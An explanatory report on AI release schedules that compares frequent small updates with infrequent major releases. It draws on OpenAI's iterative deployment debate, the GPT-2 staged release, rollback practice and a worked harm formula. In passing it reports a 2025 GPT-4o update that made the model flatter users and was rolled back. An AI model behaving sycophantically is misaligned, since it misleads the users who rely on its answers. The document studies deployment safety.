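# Are frequent small updates to AI models safer than infrequent major releases?

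## What counts as an update, and what would make one schedule safer than another?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), adjust models already in use, sometimes several times a month, and occasionally launch a new one under a new name. Either kind of change can make a model worse at something it used to do well, lead it to flatter its users, or give it an ability that criminals can misuse. People who study or build these systems disagree about whether frequent small changes are safer than occasional large ones, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "update" and "safer" each cover several different things.

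### The layers a developer can change

The deepest layer is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. This layer is the slowest to change. LifeArchitect's tracking page *GPT 6*, an outside estimate, puts pre-training for OpenAI's GPT-6 at roughly January to July 2026. In practice, a developer cannot undo one part of pre-training. It can only return to an older model, and only while that model is still running. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models because they take up computing capacity that new ones need. It gives affected customers at least 60 days' notice and has committed to keeping the weights in long-term storage.

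Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model write responses, scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, in about a year, each with new post-training. A developer can undo such an update by putting the earlier weights back into service. When OpenAI did this in April 2025, it took about 24 hours because the company was trying to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

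The system prompt is a set of plain-text instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic occasionally rewrites it without changing the model. Those rewrites do not affect customers who use Claude through the API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A developer can change a system prompt within hours. In the April 2025 case, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on Sunday night to limit the bad update's effects, and began the slower return to the old weights on Monday.

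The harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and settings, can change while the model stays the same. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted the tool its hosted agents use to fetch web pages, so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the change was meant to make it harder for private data to leak out. Developers can also add filters without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put safeguards around the model that pass queries on some topics to a less capable one, Claude Opus 4.8.

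Settings of this kind are quick to reverse once somebody knows they are wrong. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on two of its settings. It accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which is meant for people who want deeper reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A fault lasts for as long as it takes to notice and then reverse, so making changes easy to reverse shortens only part of that time.

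### Shipping a change and taking it back

An *update* is any change to a model already in use, whether to its weights, its system prompt or its harness. A *major release* is the launch of a new named model, usually with a large change in ability and its own safety report, called a system card.

A *regression* is a change that makes behaviour worse in some respect than it was in the previous version, even if the update improves the model in other ways. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice mode more natural intonation, and warned in the same notice that the update might occasionally lower audio quality, with unexpected variations in tone and pitch. OpenAI knew about this regression when it released the update, but most regressions that cause trouble are unknown at release.

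Developers commonly handle uncertainty about a change in two ways. In a *staged rollout*, they give the change to a small share of users first and widen access if nothing goes wrong, which limits how many people a fault can reach. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying subscribers. It had judged that the model's hacking ability had reached the level it calls "Critical", 9to5Mac reported. In an *A/B test*, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups, but only on what it chose to record. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use.

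If the change turns out badly, the developer can *roll back* the model, returning users to the earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

### Four things that "frequent" runs together

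A developer decides separately how often to ship, how much to change each time (the step size), how much to test each change, and how many people get it at once. People who argue about release schedules tend to use "frequent" to describe updates that are also small, lightly tested, and released to everybody at once.

One developer might ship a change every Monday, after testing each one for three weeks and then releasing it to 1% of users for a few days before everyone else gets it. A second might ship twice a year, testing the finished version for four days and releasing it to everyone at once. The first developer ships 26 times as often and tests each change about five times as long, which is possible because the tests overlap. But it needs the staff and computers to run three sets of tests at the same time, and by the time a change ships, two others have altered the model it was meant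 for.

Real launches can resemble the second developer's. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the company made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the last three to four days before launch. OpenAI therefore had at most those few days to test the final version, however much it had tested earlier ones.

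The time between releases also doesn't determine how much a model changes. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4, and called it "an incremental update". It launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 57 days after Opus 4.8, and called it "a step-change improvement". Anthropic was describing its own products, so its wording deserves some skepticism, but by its account the larger change came after the shorter interval.

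The same release schedule can be gradual for some users and abrupt for others, because exposure depends on the product as much as on the schedule. Businesses that reach Claude through the API choose a version by name and can stay on it until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and retired its predecessor, Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2026, so Opus 4.1 users had about eight months to test the newer model and choose when to switch. People in a chat app often have no such choice. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

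### Three meanings of "safer"

One schedule could be safer than another in three senses. It could cause less total harm, measured by multiplying the number of people each fault reaches by how long it lasts and how badly it affects each of them, then adding up the results over a year. It could lower the chance of severe harm that a rollback can't repair, such as a model helping somebody carry out a destructive cyberattack. Or it could make responsibility clearer, so that after something has gone wrong, an injured user, a regulator or a court can establish which version was running, what had changed in it and who approved the change.

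A schedule can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose frequent updates introduce ten small faults a year, each reaching a million people for one day, while a yearly release introduces one fault that reaches 50 million people for two days. If the faults are equally unpleasant, the frequent schedule causes 10 million person-days of trouble and the yearly one 100 million, so the frequent schedule does a tenth of the total harm. But suppose also that the developer announced none of the small updates, while the yearly release had a name, a date and a published report. The yearly schedule is then better on responsibility, because somebody harmed by one of the small faults may never find out which version they were using.

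The sum does not measure the risk of severe harm, which depends on whether a dangerous ability gets past the developer's checks. A schedule with very few everyday faults might still let one through. The three meanings also call for different evidence. Incident counts can roughly settle a question about total harm, but they are little help with an event that is rare or has not yet happened. Arguments about such an event have to rest on how good the checks are. For responsibility, the relevant evidence is the records that a developer keeps and publishes.

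### The pace in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic launched seven models for general use in 2025 and, by the dates in its release notes, twelve between 5 February and 9 November 2026. OpenAI has moved at a similar speed. GPT-6 came out about a year after GPT-5 and about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. Further versions followed within weeks. The table lists recent releases in order for four product lines. Opus and Fable are Anthropic's, and Fable is the more capable. Astra is OpenAI's line for demanding professional work, and Sol is its cheaper line for everyday use (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

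| Model | Launched | Days after the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
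| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 49 |

OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September after deciding that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

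Companies also make smaller changes between these launches. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, then a change to the style of its responses, then similar changes to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, all without a new version number. Anthropic posted changes to its platform on fifteen separate days in October 2026, only one of which included a new model. Many of the other entries concern billing or account management and would not affect safety, but a few, like the restriction on fetching web pages, change what an agent can do.

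Model names don't reliably distinguish updates from releases. GPT-6.1 Sol had its own name and launch page, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls it "an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol". It replaced that model after seven days, according to a post by the testing firm Artificial Analysis quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026). GPT-5.3 Instant got a new version number for changes that OpenAI described as mostly about tone, relevance and conversational flow. In October 2025, however, the company retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise people in mental or emotional distress and began sending such conversations to it. The model kept its old name, although the change mattered more to the people affected than many new versions do.

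Some launches change several things on the same day. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic released a more capable model, adjusted its safety interventions, cut costs for some users and added privacy safeguards for businesses. A customer whose results shifted that week would have had to work out whether the new weights or the new safeguards caused the shift.

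## Why do some developers say that small, frequent steps are safer?

A developer could make each launch a smaller change by releasing intermediate versions of a model while it is still in training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, suggested this in April 2023, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Brockman wanted AI to have "early and frequent contact with reality" so that developers would notice where their predictions had been wrong. He thought it would be easy to create "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" by deploying successive checkpoints of one training run, and he contrasted this with OpenAI's history of "infrequent major model upgrades".

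A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves partway through training. Training a large model can take months, and the checkpoint from month four is usually somewhat more capable than the one from month three. If OpenAI released both, users would get the new abilities in two steps, and OpenAI could watch how people used the earlier checkpoint before releasing the later one.

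Saving a checkpoint takes little effort, but each one released to the public would need its own post-training and safety tests. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its training had finished. Doing the same for monthly checkpoints would have meant running at least six of these efforts at once, so OpenAI would more likely have shortened each one.

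OpenAI does not seem to have turned the idea of smaller steps into a plan. In March 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's releases still felt like leaps. Altman replied that "maybe we should be doing our releasing even more iteratively" but admitted he didn't know what that would mean, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

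### How OpenAI arrived at the policy

OpenAI's broader policy, called iterative deployment, is to release AI systems in steps and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The company had already released a model in steps in 2019, when it published four versions of GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), came out in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news or impersonate others in email. Spacing out the releases gave it time to study the risks and apply findings from the smaller models to the larger ones.

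Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the second-largest 6.72 and the largest 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small size of the last increase made the company more willing to publish the largest version. Earlier, in August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had said that the company might change its plan if a partner's findings or malicious use of the second-largest version gave it reason to.

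By February 2023 OpenAI was making a more general case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to gain experience with less powerful systems first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and favoured "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the theory behind the policy. The company used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. A developer can then learn from the system people are already using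 how to make the next one safe, and so, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's statements are not a formal argument, but together they depend on five premises:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each system resembles the one before it.
2. Real use shows faults that a developer's tests miss.
3. Lessons from one system carry over to the next.
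4. The developer can undo its mistakes.
5. Society adapts better to many small changes than to a few large ones.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also rely on continuity, and they define it more exactly. They assume that general ability rises fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. They allow for surprises as long as these are rare, affect only narrow skills, and don't take a model from very poor to reliable at a task in one jump. Their assumption would be false if a new model could reliably do many kinds of work that its predecessor couldn't do at all, without a matching increase in those resources.

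Most of the evidence suggests that AI models improve gradually, but there are some large exceptions. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind cite work by Owen, who predicted scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a wide margin. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a task. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and that jump came with a more than tenfold increase in computing power. François Chollet, who co-created the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, called OpenAI's o3 model a "surprising and important step-function increase", according to a commentary from the legal research group LawAI. OpenAI had built o3 with a new training approach. The DeepMind researchers think a new technique is unlikely to cause a large jump in general ability,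 but they don't rule it out.

Even if the curve is smooth, a developer can move a long way along it between releases. The DeepMind assumption covers resources but not calendar time, because AI may speed up AI research. If progress became five times faster, a developer that had been releasing a model every ten weeks would have to release one every two weeks to keep its steps the same size. It would then have only two weeks to learn from each release. OpenAI's argument treats small steps and time to learn as going together, but in this case a developer would have to give up some of one to keep the other.

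The best early evidence that real use reveals hidden faults comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to a limited group of outside developers in 2020. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Existing tests often failed to reflect these risks. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers to hinder propaganda, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of the company's rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that internal use of a long-running model had similarly exposed failures that the company's tests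 had missed.

This way of learning fails for faults that users don't notice or have reason to hide. During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI watched public forums and found people discussing misuse but little sign that they were acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those backed by governments, are much harder to observe. Little sign of misuse is therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous users. Learning from releases also exposes the public to any harm the faults cause. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. If a developer could have found the same fault with a longer test or a smaller group of volunteers, the discovery doesn't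 justify a wide release.

Lessons carry over from one system to the next when the systems differ in degree rather than in kind. For example, OpenAI could see the trend in GPT-2's credibility scores flattening across three sizes of the model. Lessons carried over less well to GPT-3, because OpenAI's earlier research had focused particularly on influence operations, which turned out to be only part of the problem. The premise no longer holds if safeguards that worked on one model fail on its successor, perhaps because the successor learned differently or has an ability the older model lacked. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

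Whether a developer can undo a mistake depends first on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it. Once the weights are public, as with every version of GPT-2, anybody with a copy can keep using them. A developer may also lose control by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

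Some consequences also remain after a model is rolled back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT mattered mainly as "a starting gun" for spending on AI, and restoring earlier weights would not have reversed that. A rollback would not help the victims of a severe attack that was already over, either.

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place, and Altman said in 2024 that "AI and surprise don't go together". But if a year's progress arrives in twelve monthly updates instead of one launch, society still has only a year to adapt. The updates let people see sooner where things are heading, but only if people notice them. When Fridman joked that OpenAI could release versions 4.71 and 4.72, he added that people like to celebrate milestones,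 and Altman agreed. If people adapt mainly to milestones, a stream of minor updates could leave them less prepared than a launch that everybody hears about.

Abrupt changes do cause problems. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and immediately cut off access to older models, which set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer. OpenAI could have avoided some of that anger by keeping the old models available, without making GPT-5 a smaller step.

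### Two policies with one name

"Iterative deployment" can mean releasing each new level of ability to the public instead of developing in secret until the technology is far more powerful. It can also mean updating a live product often. OpenAI blurred the two in 2023 when it called its releases of successively more powerful systems "continuous deployment", the software engineering term for putting many small changes into live use as soon as each passes its tests.

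Small steps can mean releasing a series of more capable models or repeatedly updating a model that people already use. GPT-2 is a nearly pure example of the first policy. OpenAI released it at four levels of ability, roughly three months apart, and a copy that a user had downloaded stayed the same. GPT-4o is an example of the second, since OpenAI kept adjusting it through post-training after people had started using it. A developer can also follow different update policies for one family of models at the same time. In June 2023, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI assured customers that models in the API were "static" and would not change without notice. Willison (2023) suspected that the models in ChatGPT changed much more often.

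Evidence for one policy may therefore do little to support the other. By letting outsiders use GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that spammers wanted it, and it could have discovered the same thing from a model that never changed. Frequent updates might even have slowed the learning, because OpenAI would have collected less data on each version. Conversely, a developer learns almost nothing from a hundred harmless adjustments to a chatbot's tone about whether to release a model that has just become good at hacking. Software teams have made frequent updates for longer, so it makes more sense to judge the practice by their experience.

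Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noticed the difference between the two policies in OpenAI's 2025 account. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys models very often with minor changes between them. He thought OpenAI might not be able to do this because some of its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. He was not convinced that one system would have much the same impact as the last. His objection applies to releasing a new model whenever one is ready, but in theory it would not have applied to Brockman's checkpoints, because each release would have added only a little ability.

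### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 account, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of its earlier outlook, in which developers expected a sudden leap and so treated a weak model with great caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected in March 2025. He had helped write the 2019 report on GPT-2 and was first author of the company's 2022 account of learning from deployment, so he was defending his own work as well as iterative deployment. Nolan quotes him as writing that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and Brundage denied that this approach depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

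The documents from 2019 largely support him. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by citing the risk of misuse, the chance to learn from smaller models, and the public's need for time to adapt. OpenAI repeated the last two reasons in 2025 to argue for its new approach. However, OpenAI may have worked out part of the staged plan along the way. It decided in February 2019 not to release the full model, and MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May. Some researchers called the February decision a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

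OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it appears to have reworded the disputed passage. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI described "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release" instead. The new wording is a little closer to Brundage's account, but OpenAI still uses GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking.

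Brundage's main concern was how OpenAI was using this history. He feared that the company was setting a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify caution, and it would otherwise "just keep shipping". The harmless outcome with GPT-2 can't justify that rule. A precaution against a one-in-ten danger will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, and OpenAI only knew that the smaller versions had caused little trouble because it had released them first and watched. Frequent releases would make the burden even harder to meet, since anyone who wanted to delay one would have only a few weeks to gather the evidence.

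OpenAI's 2025 account is more balanced than Brundage's criticism might suggest. In it, OpenAI wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and described testing dangerous behaviour in secure settings before any release. Brundage praised most of the document. They disagree about what a developer should do by default when there is little evidence, and a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to prefer release in that situation.

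### Knowing when to stop

Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions. He objects to the assumption that progress will have no abrupt "phase changes", meaning points where existing safeguards stop working or no longer fit the new threats. He thinks several OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and o1, may already have been such changes. He thinks iterative deployment works well only if the developer also uses each release "to figure out when to stop". He also thinks a company can responsibly move faster when it keeps the weights to itself, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He thinks it made sense for OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages for this reason, although critics at the time wanted the full model published immediately.

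He also regards OpenAI's policy as primarily a business decision that the safety case happens to support for now, and he calls the agreement between the two "essentially a coincidence". The safety argument could still be right, but OpenAI's enthusiasm for releasing models is poor evidence that releasing them is safe, since the company would probably want to do so anyway.

OpenAI has accepted in principle that deployment should have limits. In 2023 it said it expected to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. In 2025 it added that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* goes further and states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". These commitments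 meet some of the critics' demands, but they are too general to establish which findings would stop a particular release. For hard cases, the company refers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate set of rules for severe risks.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see a more limited role for learning from users. They value iterative deployment because a model's many users will probably discover abilities that its developer missed. For severe risks, however, they argue that developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do. They would extrapolate from current trends and build defences early, for instance by improving the detection of misuse before models become much better at hacking. They value continuity chiefly because it makes this planning possible.

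Brockman's emphasis had shifted by September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he spoke of "pacing" and of treating safety, security and alignment (making models act as people intend) as requirements alongside ability. He said this work was "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". If so, OpenAI can release more often only if it adds staff and computing power for safety work, tests each release less, or makes each change small enough to need less testing.

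## When does splitting a large change into small ones reduce harm?

If a developer plans 24 changes to a model over a year and they contain three faults, those faults exist whether it releases the changes in two batches or one at a time. Splitting the work can affect how many of the faults get past testing, how long each one lasts and how many people encounter it. But it also means more releases, and something new can go wrong in each one. A rough formula helps to weigh these effects.

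### A formula for yearly harm

> Yearly harm = (faults in the changes × escape rate + releases × risk added by each release) × (days to notice + days to undo) × users exposed × severity

The first bracket is the number of faults that reach users in a year. Some of these faults come from the changes themselves. The *escape rate* is the share of faults in the changes that the developer's tests miss, so with three such faults a year and an escape rate of 10%, 0.3 faults a year reach users, or about one every three years. Other faults come from the release process, whatever the release contains. An engineer may load the wrong file or alter the wrong setting, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The second bracket is how long a fault lasts, from the day users first encounter it until they have a sound version again. Severity is the harm a fault does to one user in one day.

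The numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose every release reaches all users at once and all faults are equally severe. The last two terms are then the same for every schedule, so we only need to compare the number of fault-days. A fault-day is one day on which one fault affects every user.

The first developer puts the 24 changes into two large releases and tests each at length. Its escape rate is 10%, and each release adds a risk of 0.02, or one extra fault in every fifty releases. The total is 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.34 faults a year. The developer takes 4 days to notice a fault and 11 more to undo it, which gives 0.34 × 15 = 5.1 fault-days a year.

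The second developer ships each change alone, after lighter tests that miss 40% of faults. It lets through 3 × 0.40 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.68 faults a year. It takes 4 days to notice each fault but only 2 to undo it, so its total is 1.68 × 6 = 10.1, about twice the harm of the large releases. A third developer ships just as often but has automated tests that miss only 10% of faults. Its total is 0.78 × 6 = 4.7, slightly below that of the large releases.

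| Schedule | Escape rate | Faults reaching users per year | Days each lasts | Fault-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large releases | 10% | 0.34 | 15 | 5.1 |
| 24 small releases, lightly tested | 40% | 1.68 | 6 | 10.1 |
| 24 small releases, well tested | 10% | 0.78 | 6 | 4.7 |

The break-even escape rate is about 12%. The small releases break even when their total is 5.1, which, divided by 6 days, allows 0.85 faults a year. The 24 releases themselves account for 0.48 of those, leaving 0.37 for the changes, or about 12% of three. On these numbers, a developer could test small changes only slightly less before losing the benefit of splitting.

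The advantage of well-tested small releases is also slight. It disappears if each release adds a risk of 0.024 instead of 0.02, or if faults in small releases take half a day longer to notice. But if releasing itself added no risk, the break-even escape rate would rise to 25%.

Published figures on that term are hard to use. Roth (2015) wrote that most outages of Google's services result from deploying a change, and Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of advice for engineers, also attributes most incidents to new software or new settings. Neither separates faults in the change from mistakes in releasing it, and only the release mistakes increase when a developer splits the same changes into more releases. Google recommends automating releases partly because manual steps lead to mistakes.

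The formula also assumes that splitting a change leaves the total number of faults the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) provides some evidence about this for language models. It compares human grades of how well a passage answers a search query with grades from successive versions of several models. It counts a regression wherever the older version gave the right grade and the newer one didn't. With the simpler of its two prompts, the regression rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

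The small update broke far fewer grades than the large one, but users of a frequently updated model go through many small updates. Twelve updates that each broke 2.3% of the grades could together break 27.6%, about as many as the single large update, if each broke different grades and no later version repaired them. GPT-5 Mini was also worse overall than its predecessor on this prompt, so the comparison partly reflects one bad upgrade.

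### Keeping the escape rate down

A developer with a fixed amount of staff time for testing could spend only a twelfth as much on each of 24 releases as on each of two. Small releases become practical when repeating the tests takes little staff time. DORA's *Working in small batches*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, lists the large fixed overhead of handing work from developers to testers as one reason companies ship in large batches. Automation reduces that overhead, and the 10% escape rate in the third row of the table depends on automation.

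A developer can also test its riskiest changes more closely than the rest. Meta uses a machine-learning model to score each proposed code change for the risk of causing an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose the second developer could do as well, and tested the flagged changes closely enough to cut their escape rate to 10%, leaving the rest at 40%. The number of faults from the changes that get past testing would fall from 1.2 a year to 0.66, and the total from 10.1 fault-days to 6.8. That is still more than the large releases cause, but the developer would have tested only two or three of its 24 changes closely.

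Splitting a large change reduces harm only if somebody can tell in advance which changes are risky, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, studied code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, which had been freezing all changes during live events. The number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of trouble, and the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. A large edit to simple code may therefore be safer than a short edit to complex code. The same probably holds for a language model, where one new sentence in the system prompt can affect every conversation.

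Average scores can also hide faults, because a new model can score higher overall and still get questions wrong that its predecessor answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for such errors in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They tried several ways to predict these errors, such as using the new model's confidence or how much its answers had changed, but none worked best for every task and update.

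A developer that checks only whether the average has risen would miss these losses however often it releases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests testing each category of risk separately and blocking a release if any category falls below its standard. In an exploratory trial on several model versions, such tests found regressions that the overall scores had missed. They would lower the escape rate for both large and small releases, but a frequent schedule needs them more because it leaves less room for error.

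### Why a large release takes longer to undo

In the example, small releases can do as well as large ones only because the developer can undo them in 2 days instead of 11. If it could also undo the large ones in 2 days, they would cause 0.34 × 6 = 2.0 fault-days a year. The small releases would cause more than that even with perfect tests, because the risk from releasing 24 times a year alone accounts for 2.9 fault-days.

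A small release is easier to roll back than a large one, more because of what people want to keep than because of the technology. If one of the twelve changes in a large release is faulty, a rollback also removes the other eleven. Users may already rely on some of them, and the teams that built them want them live. The developer is therefore tempted to leave the release in place while it finds the fault and writes and tests a patch, and users have to live with the fault until then. Rolling back a single-change release removes little else that people want to keep.

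The engineer josvisser describes this pressure in the newsletter *Wednesday Wisdom*. A release had broken part of a website, and the people who wrote the faulty code were asleep nine time zones away. The engineer rolled the site back for the first time in its roughly ten-year history, which caused outrage because many colleagues now had to wait a week for their work to go live. With two releases a year, the wait might have been six months.

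A rollback is also harder to check when it covers more edits. *You can't have a rollback button* points out that a push to a live system contains many separate edits, and that engineers have to check whether they can safely reverse each one. It recommends reversing a small piece by shipping a new change, and giving new features off switches.

Rolling back to a worse version also causes regressions. Yu and colleagues found a regression rate of 6.7% when they moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but 21.8% when they moved back. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for withdrawing or restricting frontier models, lists further disincentives, including coordination problems and harm to the company that runs the model.

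A developer could undo a large release in less than 11 days. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, although the update combined several intended improvements. A developer of large releases could decide in advance to roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. In the example, large releases would do no more harm than the well-tested small ones if the developer could undo them in less than about 10 days. Sheng and Lu built a proof of concept for a partial alternative, which keeps the new model in use but sends the questions it seems likely to get wrong to the old one. A developer using it would have to keep both models running.

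### Changes that do harm only in combination

Two changes can each work well alone but cause a failure together. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, called this interference. Splitting a release doesn't prevent it, because earlier changes stay in the system and each new one has to work with all of them. Twenty-four changes form 276 pairs, and users will have encountered every pair by the end of the year whether the changes ship in small updates or major releases.

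Smaller releases add fewer new pairs at a time, though. If 24 changes ship in two releases of twelve, the first adds 66 pairs and the second adds 210. If they ship one at a time, the tenth release adds nine pairs and the last adds 23, and every new pair includes the newest change. If something breaks on release, removing that change will normally stop the problem, even when an older change contributed to it.

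Code changes that pass their tests separately can fail when combined. Uber's engineers measured how often this happened in nine months of data on the company's phone apps (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019, *Keeping Master Green at Scale*). When two pending changes touched the same part of the code, there was a 5% chance that they would conflict in this way. With sixteen such changes, the chance was 40%. Before one launch of the passenger app, hundreds of changes that had passed individually made the app perform substantially worse, and engineers spent several hours narrowing down the cause.

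Uber responded by testing each change together with those ahead of it in the queue. If it did this one change at a time, with a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last in line would wait more than 20 days. Uber therefore predicts which changes will pass and tests the most likely combinations in parallel. A developer that makes 24 changes a year has no such queue, but it would still have to test each change on top of all the earlier ones, because a test against January's version would leave out the changes made since then.

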